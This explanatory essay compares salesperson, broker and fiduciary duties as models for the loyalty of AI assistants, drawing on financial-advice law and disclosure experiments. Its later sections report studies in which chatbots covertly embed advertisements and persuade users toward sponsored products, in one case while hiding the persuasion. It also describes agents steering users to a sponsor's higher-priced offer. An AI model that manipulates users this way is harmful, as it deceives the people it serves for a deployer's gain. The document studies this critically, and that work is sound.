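# Salesperson, broker and fiduciary duties as models for the loyalty of AI assistants

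## Three kinds of adviser and the conflict they share

People who buy investments, insurance, loans or cars often rely on advice from someone who earns money when they buy. The law treats such advisers differently depending on whom they act for. A salesperson acts for the seller. A broker arranges deals between two sides and usually earns a payment on each deal. A fiduciary acts for the client and must put the client's interests first. One person can hold more than one of these roles, and customers often cannot tell which they are dealing with. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have struggled for decades with the resulting conflicts of interest in financial advice. AI assistants raise the same problem when they recommend products while businesses pay the companies behind them.

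### Salesperson, broker and fiduciary

When a shop assistant tells a customer that a jacket suits them, both know that the assistant works for the shop. The law forbids the assistant to misrepresent the jacket but requires little else. The moral duties arguably go further. *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (2001), a paper in business ethics, gives salespeople four "prima facie" duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Salespeople should warn customers of hazards, refrain from lying and deception, answer questions about the product fully and honestly, and avoid steering customers toward purchases that they have reason to think will do harm. How much warning a customer needs depends on what most people already know. On this account, a tobacco seller need not explain that smoking is dangerous, but a car salesperson should tell the buyer of a car with anti-lock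 brakes not to pump them in an emergency. None of these duties requires the salesperson to mention that another shop sells a better jacket for less.

Brokers are harder to classify. Under the statutory definition given in *Broker-Dealer Registration*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a broker is in the business of carrying out securities trades for other people's accounts, whereas a dealer trades for its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI)* (2019), brokers typically make one-off recommendations, earn a commission on each trade and have no continuing duty to monitor the customer's finances. Investment advisers, a separate profession under US law, typically give continuing advice for a fixed fee or a percentage of the assets they manage, and the law treats them as fiduciaries. Customers have trouble telling the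 two apart. Many firms are registered as both, and brokers use dozens of titles, including "financial advisor".

Whether a broker owes the customer loyalty depends on what the broker has undertaken to do. This point decided a recent British case on car finance. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) describes the usual transaction, in which a customer picks a car, the dealer finds a lender, and the lender pays the dealer a commission that the customer hears little or nothing about. The customers argued that the dealers had acted as fiduciaries when they looked for the loans, which would have made the commissions secret profits or bribes.

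The UK Supreme Court disagreed because the dealers wanted throughout to sell cars at a profit, as any reasonable onlooker would have known, and finding a loan was one step in the sale. It compared a dealer to a wine waiter, who thinks about what will suit the diner's meal without taking on a duty to act only in the diner's interests. A promise to find the most suitable loan did not change this, since a person can offer to find a good deal and still intend to profit from it. The Court of Appeal had relied on the customers' vulnerability and their trust in the dealers. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because a fiduciary duty comes from an undertaking, express or implied, to set one's own interests aside. It left room for a different answer where only someone who sets their own interests aside could sensibly provide the service.

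A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act for another person in a relationship of trust. Standard English examples are trustees, company directors and solicitors. Their distinguishing obligation is the duty of loyalty, which English law supports with two strict rules. Under the no-conflict rule, fiduciaries must not put themselves in a position where their own interest may conflict with the client's. The no-profit rule forbids them to profit personally from their position. Only the client's fully informed consent lifts either rule. Fiduciaries who take an unauthorised profit hold it for the client from the moment they receive it, even if they hid nothing.

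American law is similar. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out common-law rules for agents, people who agree to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. An agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work. The client's consent can excuse the benefit, but only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses every fact that would reasonably affect the client's judgment, and otherwise deals fairly. A line in small print saying that "we may receive a commission" would probably fall well short of that. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives an example of a breach. A client sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, bills the client for $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has been disloyal even though the client received the right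 widgets at the price the client named.

The duty of care is separate from the duty of loyalty and requires the competence and diligence that the role calls for. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund because she never looked up its charges breaches her duty of care. If she knew the charges and recommended the fund for its commission, she would breach her duty of loyalty. Many people owe a duty of care without owing loyalty. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of plumbers, whose customers rely on them for competent work, though this reliance creates no fiduciary duty.

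### How commission creates the conflict

An adviser has a conflict of interest when the adviser, or the company behind the adviser, gains from advice that is worse for the person who receives it. An adviser can have this incentive and still give good advice. In financial advice, the conflict usually comes from commission, which the seller of a product pays to whoever recommended it. Referral fees and affiliate fees are forms of commission. Sellers pay some commission in one sum at the sale and the rest over the life of the contract. The trade calls the second kind "trail commission" (*Consumer Protection in Markets with Advice*, 2016).

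The basis of a payment matters as well as its size. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping websites charge sellers a referral fee that is a considerable fraction of the price, so the site earns more when a shopper buys a more expensive version of the same product. In the car finance case, one customer, Mr Johnson, borrowed £6,399 to buy a second-hand Suzuki. The lender paid the dealer £1,650.95 for the introduction, about a quarter of the loan and 55% of the total interest and fees he was to pay. The dealer's paperwork referred to a select panel of lenders but did not mention that this lender had a right of first refusal. The Supreme Court found the relationship between Johnson and the lender unfair under consumer credit law and awarded him the commission with interest, even though the dealer was not a fiduciary.

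The commission in Johnson's case did not necessarily cost him anything. The judge who first heard the case found that Johnson's instalments would have been the same without it. Higher courts rejected that judge's conclusion on fairness, but the finding illustrates how an adviser's gain can differ from the customer's loss.

There is also an economic argument for commission. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models a broker who advises customers on which specialised product suits them. When customers are wary of the broker's motives, a commission that depends on the sale can give the broker a reason to find out which product is suitable. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows that disclosure rules and caps on commission can have unintended effects when product providers compete through the payments they offer advisers. Removing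 commission may therefore remove some useful advice as well as the bias.

The same question arises for an AI assistant when a sponsor (a business that pays to have its products shown or recommended) pays the deployer (the company that offers the assistant to users). Some assistants already carry advertising. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. A human buying agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, while a salesperson for the more expensive seller would just be doing their job. The user, who may never learn of the $425 offer, cannot easily tell which of the two the assistant resembles. Bias can also enter before the final ranking, through the questions the assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*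 (2026) explains that a shopping assistant can ask mainly about a feature on which the sponsored product excels, and the user's truthful answers can then lead an otherwise faithful recommender to the worse choice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes separating the roles, with general assistants acting for buyers and other agents openly selling for merchants. Software cannot be a fiduciary in any useful sense, since it has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, therefore place the duty on the deployer and on the developer, the company that trained the underlying model.

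### Two funds

Suppose a customer has $10,000 to invest for 20 years. An adviser can recommend either of two funds, both of which grow at 5% a year before charges.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual charge | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Annual payment to the adviser | none | 0.5% |
| Growth after charges | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Value after 20 years | about $25,540 | about $21,910 |

The final values are 10,000 × 1.048²⁰ and 10,000 × 1.04²⁰, so the customer in Fund B loses about $3,630 (L). Nearly two thirds of L is the extra charges, and the rest is the growth that money would have earned had it stayed invested. The adviser's commission (b) is 0.5% of the fund's value at the start of each year, which adds up to about $1,490 over the 20 years. The customer therefore loses roughly $2.40 for every dollar the adviser gains.

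The customer may well never notice, because the difference in charges is about $80 in the first year and Fund B still more than doubles the original investment after 20 years.

### When steering pays

Steering here means recommending Fund B to a customer for whom Fund A is better. The following condition for when it pays is this reference's own simplification:

**q(b − wL) > pD**

| Term | Meaning | Base case |
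|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the customer follows the advice | 0.8 |
| b | the adviser's total commission | $1,490 |
| w | weight the adviser gives to the customer's loss | 0.3 |
| L | the customer's loss | $3,630 |
| p | chance of detection | no penalty, so pD = 0 |
| D | penalty on detection | no penalty, so pD = 0 |

The left side is what the adviser expects to gain by steering, minus any discomfort the adviser feels about the customer's loss. In the base case, this is 0.8 × (1,490 − 0.3 × 3,630), or about $321. The right side is the expected penalty. It is outside the bracket because a regulator can punish a bad recommendation whether or not the customer acts on it.

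This simple calculation treats a dollar in year 20 as equal to a dollar today and assumes that a customer who ignores the advice buys Fund A anyway. It also gives no value to the advice itself, although Inderst and Ottaviani's argument for commission depends on that value.

The weight w stands for conscience, or for fear of losing the customer's future business. When w is 0.3, the adviser treats each dollar the customer loses as 30 cents of their own. Above about 0.41 (b divided by L), the adviser would recommend Fund A even without a rule. But caring about the customer's loss has no effect when the customer loses nothing, as the first judge found with Johnson's instalments. This is one reason for fiduciary law to have a no-profit rule, which applies to the payment whether or not the client is worse off.

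Regulators have tried four remedies, and each acts mainly on a different term.

**Disclosure lowers q.** A customer who learns about the commission may discount the advice. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the gain from steering halves to about $160, but with no penalty the adviser still gains whenever q is above zero. A disclosure-only regime, which allows the conflict as long as the customer is told, therefore protects customers who change their minds but leaves the adviser with an incentive to steer. Disclosure may also not lower q much. In *How (not) To Pay for (Financial) Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) quote a US financial reform paper which warned that consumers may still believe a mortgage broker is working for them even after the broker discloses the conflict.

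A suitability standard requires a recommendation to fit the customer's circumstances, though it need not be the best available. This caps the customer's loss, L, by excluding the worst products, but it can also strengthen the adviser's incentive to steer. Suppose the rule excludes Fund B (in practice a 1.0% fund might well pass) and the adviser turns to Fund C, which charges 0.7% and pays the same 0.5% commission. The customer's loss falls to about $2,330. Because the adviser then has less of a loss to feel bad about, the adviser's gain from steering rises from $321 to about $670.

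**A duty of loyalty raises the expected penalty, pD.** In the base case, pD has to exceed $321. If an adviser who is caught only has to hand over the $1,490, the chance of detection must be above about 22%. If that chance is 1%, the penalty must exceed $32,000, more than three times the customer's original investment. A strict duty may therefore change very little if detection is weak. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect detection to be a problem with AI agents because users cannot see the steering and each user's loss is usually small.

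**A commission ban sets b to zero.** The left side then becomes about −$870, and an adviser who gives the customer's loss any weight prefers Fund A. The regulator still has to enforce the ban, but payments between companies leave records, so they should be easier to find than a slanted recommendation. The adviser also needs another source of income, such as an hourly fee from the customer. The ban covers only commissions. A bank that recommends its own fund, or a deployer whose assistant recommends the deployer's own products, gains through its profit margin instead, so b stays above zero.

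## What happens when advisers disclose their conflicts

Disclosure is the lightest of the four remedies and usually the first that regulators try. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. *The unintended consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sah and Cain, 2012), though critical of disclosure, accepts that it needs only minimal regulation and costs less than more thorough remedies. Disclosure also leaves the decision with the customer. A ban applies to everyone, but many loans and medical treatments suit some people and harm others, as *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) points out. And disclosure lets commission-paid services continue, so people who would never pay an adviser by the hour can still get advice, and an AI assistant that carries advertising can stay free.

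Disclosure can also help outsiders oversee advisers, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) acknowledge in *Insinuation Anxiety*. The evidence from medicine is mixed. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, cite one study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. They cite another in which a later federal law barely changed drug companies' average payments to doctors, and the companies paid larger sums to fewer doctors.

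### How a notice should protect the customer

A disclosure protects a customer only if she notices it, understands what it implies, discounts the advice by roughly the right amount and finds a better option. Suppose the customer with $10,000 to invest has an adviser who recommends Fund B and mentions that it pays him 0.5% a year. She has to notice the remark among the other paperwork, see that the payment gives him a reason to prefer Fund B, guess how much it has influenced his recommendation, and find Fund A, which he has not mentioned.

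Customers can fail at any of these steps. Many never see the notice. In a study reported in *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists drug-company payments. Customers who do see a notice may misjudge what it means. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, people tend to imagine a conflicted adviser as someone who lies on purpose, but most bias is unconscious. Patients readily agree that conflicts sway doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being swayed.

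People find it hard to discount biased advice even after a clear warning. Their estimates shift toward a number they have just heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answers up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference.

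The last step depends on the available alternatives. A second opinion takes time and money, and asking for one can feel like an insult to the first adviser.

### Mortgage customers who misread the notice

In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers tell borrowers how much the lender was paying the broker. Much of this payment is a "yield spread premium", which a lender pays when the borrower takes a loan at a higher interest rate than the lender would have accepted. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, worried that the notice would distract borrowers from the cost of the loan by drawing attention to the broker's pay.

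Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested these disclosures on just over 500 recent mortgage customers. Each customer saw the costs of two hypothetical loans, one of which represented the broker's. Three of the five groups also saw a version of the compensation disclosure attached to that loan. When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90% of customers who saw no disclosure correctly identified the cheaper loan, compared with 63% to 72% of those who saw one. At most 3% of customers without a disclosure said they would choose the more expensive loan, compared with 16% to 27% of those with one.

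The results were worse when the two loans cost the same. At least 95% of customers without a notice recognised that the costs were equal, but only about half of those with one did. Most of the customers who got it wrong thought the loan with no notice was cheaper.

These customers had noticed the disclosure, but they mistakenly judged a loan to be worse because of it, even though the loan's full cost was on the page. The proposed rule encouraged this mistake because it applied only to brokers, so a direct lender could charge the same rate and make the same money without disclosing anything. A rule that made AI assistants label sponsors' products but not the deployer's own could similarly bias users against sponsors' products.

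The researchers had simplified the forms to make sure people saw the notice, so the results apply to borrowers who read it. Many borrowers would not read it in a full set of mortgage papers. Lacko and Pappalardo concluded that borrowers would gain more from clear figures on what each loan costs and help comparing lenders. In the two-fund example, this would mean telling the customer that Fund B will probably leave her $3,630 worse off, which is more useful to her than knowing that the adviser earns 0.5%.

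### Advisers who exaggerate more

The mortgage study held the loans fixed and looked only at borrowers. Advisers may also change their advice when they know the customer has been warned. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins.

In one experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University acted as either advisers or estimators, who stood in for customers. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more the further it exceeded the true value. In half of the groups with conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion explained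 how the adviser earned money.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the results in full:

| Average per round | Adviser earns more for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

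Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4 when the disclosure note was included. Estimators became more sceptical, but their estimates moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions, which was not statistically significant. The increase in estimators' errors was clearly significant, while the fall in their pay narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

When the conflict was disclosed, the average estimate was almost exactly right, because the advisers' exaggeration happened to cancel people's tendency to underestimate jars of coins. Individual errors still grew, partly because estimators discounted the advice by very different amounts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of how advisers behave than of how much their customers lose.

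Cain dealt with this problem by repeating the experiment with house prices, which people judge better. The 261 participants worked through four houses in fixed pairs, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed it $255,394.

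Two reasons for the exaggeration are plausible. An adviser who expects the customer to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. Disclosure may also make the adviser feel less guilty about giving biased advice because the customer has been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both mechanisms. According to Deck and Tracy, participants in that work judged biased advice less immoral when the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

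### Customers who follow advice they distrust

A customer may recognize bad advice and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. Each chooser picked one of two dice, A or B, and rolled it for a chance to win small prizes. The prizes for A were clearly better, and 98% of people in a pilot preferred them. Choosers could see both lists of prizes, so they did not need the adviser's expertise.

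When advisers had no conflict, 93% of choosers picked A. Other advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. When this conflict was hidden, 42% of choosers picked B, compared with 76% when the adviser had to disclose it in writing. Choosers who had received bad advice trusted it less after disclosure but also felt more uncomfortable about turning it down. Once both sides know the adviser gains from a choice, the disclosure starts to sound like a request for a favour. The researchers call this the panhandler effect.

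Larger prizes did not eliminate the effect. In a second experiment, with a top prize of $50, disclosure raised the share who picked the worse die from 30% to 75%. These stakes are still small, and people might be less willing to go along with an adviser when their retirement savings are at risk.

Disclosure did not significantly change the advice in these experiments. Advisers recommended B 77% of the time when the conflict was hidden and 88% when it was disclosed. But they could only recommend A or B, and most already recommended B, so they had little room to exaggerate. The advisers' own choices fit the idea of licensing better. Advisers whose choosers took B could then roll either die themselves, and 62% took the better die after disclosure. Only 33% did when the conflict was hidden, as though they were keeping up the belief that B was good.

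The same pattern appeared outside the laboratory. Sah describes an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, in which a man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket, worth less on average, for completing a survey. Only 8% chose the ticket when he gave no advice. This rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it. Passengers said they did not want to imply he was biased.

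Disclosure can even increase trust. Surgeons sometimes tell patients with prostate cancer that they are biased toward surgery. Sah and her colleagues analysed about 250 recorded consultations and found that 71% of the patients who heard this chose surgery, against 26% of those who did not. The surgeons who disclosed their bias may have differed from the others in other ways, but a randomised experiment with about 450 men found a smaller effect in the same direction (74% against 65%). The men took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found a similar effect among blog readers, which weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure.

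### When disclosure works better

Much of the pressure in the dice experiments came from the adviser's presence, and Sah and colleagues found ways to reduce it. In one experiment, 75% of choosers picked the worse die when the adviser disclosed the conflict, but only 53% did when a note from the experimenters disclosed it. In another, the share fell to 43% when the note added that the adviser did not know about the note. These results suggest that disclosure works better from an outside source than from the adviser, but they don't show whether either is better than no disclosure, because neither experiment included a group that received none.

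In a further experiment, among choosers who decided in private, 12% picked the worse die when the conflict was hidden and 42% when it was disclosed. A cooling-off period also helped. With disclosure, 71% picked the worse die in front of the adviser, and 41% stuck with it after the adviser had left, still about twice the 21% among choosers who never learned of the conflict.

Second opinions have a better record than disclosure alone. Robertson repeated the coin-jar task online and gave participants the original advisers' average suggestions, exaggeration included. Disclosure improved participants' estimates when an unbiased adviser was also available, and having one was the strongest influence on how well they did. Robertson also found that people were poor judges of when they needed unbiased advice, which suggests that they will not buy enough of it on their own. Some US states already require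 older homeowners to consult an independent adviser before they take out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the value of their home.

Repeat dealing might keep advisers honest, since those with bad reputations lose customers. Deck and Tracy tested this with 72 people over 29 rounds. Customers chose between two advisers, used that adviser's advice to pick a jar of coins, and rated the adviser out of five stars. Advisers earned 75 cents for each customer who chose them and another 50 cents if the customer took a particular jar.

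When the conflict was hidden, reputation alone was enough to keep advisers from favouring the jar that paid them a bonus. When the experimenters disclosed the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher if it was the one that paid them. This bias is small, about 3% of what the jars held, and the evidence for it weakens under the strictest statistical test (p = 0.10). Still, it is the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure and reputation reinforced each other. Deck and Tracy also cite an experiment by Church and Kuang (2009) in which outcomes improved when customers could punish advisers directly, although the punishments were as severe as a malpractice claim.

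In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the favourable laboratory results in general. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas real advisers often believe what they say.

### Naive and wary customers

Economists explain some of these differences by what customers believe beforehand. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model of brokers, naive customers think the advice is unbiased, and product providers exploit this by charging high prices and paying high commissions. Compulsory disclosure can protect these customers by making them wary. Customers who are already wary assume the adviser earns something and discount the advice accordingly, so they learn less from disclosure.

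But discounting also has drawbacks. In Inderst and Ottaviani's work on competition between providers, the firm with the lowest production costs can afford the largest commission. Disclosure can weaken that commission's influence and shift some sales to firms with higher costs. *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares advice with and without compulsory disclosure of the adviser's bias, and finds that in many cases both sides do better without it. A customer who knows that an adviser is heavily biased will not believe any precise claim, so the adviser can convey very little. The same adviser can convey more if the customer is unsure about the bias.

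The formula from the previous section shows how the adviser's side and the customer's side combine. If disclosure lowers the chance that the customer follows the advice (q) from 0.8 to 0.5, the adviser's gain from steering falls from $321 to about $200 but stays positive. Now suppose that the adviser also feels licensed, and that the weight on the customer's loss (w) falls from 0.3 to 0.1:

0.5 × (1,490 − 0.1 × 3,630) ≈ $563

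Steering now pays 75% more than it did before disclosure. The gain would drop back below $321 only if q fell below about 0.28.

A stronger incentive to steer doesn't necessarily make customers lose more. Each steered customer now has a 50% chance of following the advice instead of 80%, so the expected loss per steered customer drops from about $2,900 to about $1,815. Customers as a group lose more only if the share whom advisers steer rises by more than 60%, or if advisers switch to recommending worse products. In an industry that already steers most of its customers, that share has little room to rise so much. But if disclosure raises q, as it did on the ferry, customers lose more because advisers have a stronger incentive to steer them and they are more likely to follow the advice.

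### Advertising inside chatbot answers

An AI assistant has no feelings to hurt, and its users usually make their decisions alone. This should remove some of the pressure that people feel with a human adviser. But the conflict is likely to be harder to notice, because the advertisement can be part of the advice.

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot on two OpenAI models that could advertise products within its answers. They gave it to 179 people in the United States, who thought they were assessing its personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and the rest saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link in the answer's bottom right corner. About half of those shown the link did not notice it, and only a handful clicked it. Most people who saw advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many took them for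 ordinary suggestions.

Without a label, people rated the advertising chatbot as more credible and helpful than the ad-free one, at least with the stronger model. With the label, they found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, and it advertised at every relevant opportunity, which a commercial service might not do. If the finding holds, deployers have a commercial reason to keep their labels inconspicuous.

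*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger trial that asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

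| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

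The detection score is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias score zero. The chat format alone made little difference, but instructing the models to persuade made a very large difference, and all five models followed that instruction about equally well.

The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, because the published margins of error are compatible with a fall of about 12 points, and the labelled and unlabelled versions ran about three weeks apart with different participants. But the labels plainly did not eliminate the persuasion. If q for the fund customer fell in the same proportion, from 0.8 to about 0.73, the adviser's gain from steering would fall only from $321 to about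 $291.

The trial measured influence rather than harm, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were no more willing to do so than the rest. The researchers then told everyone the study's purpose and offered the swap again. About 5% of participants in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. The share was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels all along, so people had evidently not learned from these what the chatbot was doing. The labels had no licensing effect on the models. Their descriptions were about as one-sided with labels as without, although a model occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

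### What the FTC's endorsement guides require

US consumer law already requires some disclosure of this kind. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, explain how the general ban on deceptive business practices applies to recommendations in advertising. Anyone who endorses a product must disclose a connection with the seller if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Payments, free products, employment and family ties can count. The endorser does not have to say how much they received. The notice must be hard to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand, and online it should be unavoidable. The guides do not have the force of law, so the FTC must show in each case that the practice was deceptive. Brokers who recommend investments have separate, more detailed duties.

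These requirements concern whether people notice and understand a disclosure. The corner link that half of Tang and colleagues' participants missed would probably not meet them. The warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' trial come much closer to what the guides require, but more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book.

Labelling sponsored products may also be insufficient, because an assistant can label every one correctly and still steer users through what it says about the alternatives. In the conversations that Salvi and colleagues analysed, the best predictors of a user choosing a sponsored book were the caveats the chatbot attached to the other books and its flat descriptions of them. Some assistants leave out the label altogether.

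## Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty in US investment advice

US investment law sets standards for advice as well as requiring disclosure, which alone would leave an adviser free to recommend almost anything. Brokers long worked under a suitability standard, while investment advisers owed their clients a fiduciary duty. In 2019 the SEC added Regulation Best Interest, a standard for brokers somewhere between the two. All three standards allow commissions on recommended products. They differ in how good the recommendation has to be and in what the firm must do about the incentive the commission creates.

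### Suitability

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member brokerage firms. Its suitability rule, *2111. Suitability*, took effect in 2012. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer, so the broker has to ask about the customer's age, finances, tax status, other investments, experience, goals, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.

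The rule contains three obligations. The first, reasonable-basis suitability, requires the broker to investigate a product well enough to understand its risks and rewards, and to reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker who recommends something he does not understand breaks the rule even if the investment turns out well. The second, customer-specific suitability, requires that the product suit the particular customer.

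Quantitative suitability concerns the number of trades. Suppose a broker moves a customer's $10,000 into a new fund every two months, and each switch costs $200. The customer pays $1,200 a year, so the account has to grow by 12% a year to break even, however sensible each fund is. FINRA sets no single limit, but it looks at this break-even figure (the "cost-equity ratio") and at how often the account turns over.

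Brokers cannot disclaim these obligations. The rule covers recommendations to buy or sell an investment and explicit recommendations to hold one. It does not cover general education, such as explaining diversification, unless the broker recommends a particular security.

To recommend Fund B under this rule, a broker must understand the fund and believe that it suits a customer who wants growth over 20 years and can afford to invest $10,000. An ordinary fund with a 1.0% charge would probably pass, and a single purchase is not excessive trading. The rule does not require the broker to compare Fund B with Fund A, and its text does not mention the broker's pay.

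Since June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest. It still protects customers who are not individuals, such as small charities. Large institutions can give up the customer-specific protection if they are able to evaluate the risks and they confirm that they are exercising independent judgment.

### Regulation Best Interest

The current text of *Regulation best interest* is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The regulation's general obligation applies when a broker recommends a security, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer, meaning an individual who will use the advice for personal, family or household purposes. Brokers must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting their own or their firm's interest ahead of the customer's.

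The regulation does not define "best interest". A broker satisfies the general obligation by meeting four narrower ones, so the practical meaning of the phrase depends on them.

The disclosure obligation requires a broker to tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, that the broker is acting in that capacity. The broker must also disclose in that notice what the customer will pay, what the service includes, any limits on the products the broker can recommend, and all material facts about conflicts of interest.

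The care obligation requires the broker to use reasonable diligence, care and skill. It closely follows the three suitability obligations but adds two requirements. The broker must weigh the recommendation's cost along with its risks and rewards, and must reasonably believe that the recommendation does not put the broker's interest ahead of the customer's.

The conflict of interest obligation falls on the firm, which must write and enforce policies for identifying conflicts and dealing with them. What the firm has to do depends on the conflict:

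| Conflict | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Any conflict connected with a recommendation, such as a fund company's payments to the firm | Disclose it or eliminate it |
| An incentive for individual brokers to put their own or the firm's interest first, such as higher pay for selling one fund | Disclose and mitigate it, unless the firm eliminates it |
| A restricted menu, such as a list of the firm's own funds | Disclose it, and prevent it from leading brokers to put their own or the firm's interest first |
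| Sales contests, quotas, bonuses and prizes for selling particular securities, or types of securities, within a limited period | Eliminate them |

The last category is narrow. A firm cannot offer a holiday to whichever broker sells the most of Fund B by the end of March, but it can pay its brokers more year-round for selling Fund B, provided it discloses the arrangement and mitigates the incentive.

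Finally, the compliance obligation requires written policies for following the regulation as a whole.

Fund B is harder to recommend under these rules. The broker has to disclose its 1.0% charge and the 0.5% commission in writing, and the firm has to reduce the broker's incentive to prefer it, for example by paying brokers the same amount whichever fund they sell. Equal pay sets the broker's own commission (b) to zero, but the firm still earns more from Fund B. The broker must also have a reason to believe that Fund B is in this customer's best interest, which is hard to see if the two funds differ only in their charges.

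The answer is less clear if the broker's firm does not sell Fund A. The regulation lets a firm offer a restricted menu of products and does not explicitly require the broker to compare them with products outside it. A broker could disclose the restriction and recommend Fund B as a reasonable way to invest for 20 years. The firm would have to show that its menu had not led the broker to put the firm's interest first, but the customer might still never hear of Fund A.

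### The fiduciary duty of investment advisers

The fiduciary duty of investment advisers comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which does not define it. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) gives the agency's view of what the duty requires. The duty covers the whole relationship with a client and consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

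The duty of care includes giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking the best overall terms for trades when the adviser chooses the broker who carries them out, and monitoring. An adviser who charges an annual percentage of the client's assets must monitor the portfolio and check that the type of account still fits the client, but one who sells a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably does not have to.

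Advisers can recommend a more expensive product if they reasonably conclude that its other features outweigh its cost. The SEC gives the example of a private equity fund for an experienced client who tolerates risk and whose portfolio lacks that kind of investment. Advisers also do not meet the duty just by recommending the cheapest product without further analysis.

Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser who already receives commission cannot write that he "may" receive it, and saying only that he has "conflicts" is too vague. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary client, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until he can explain it adequately.

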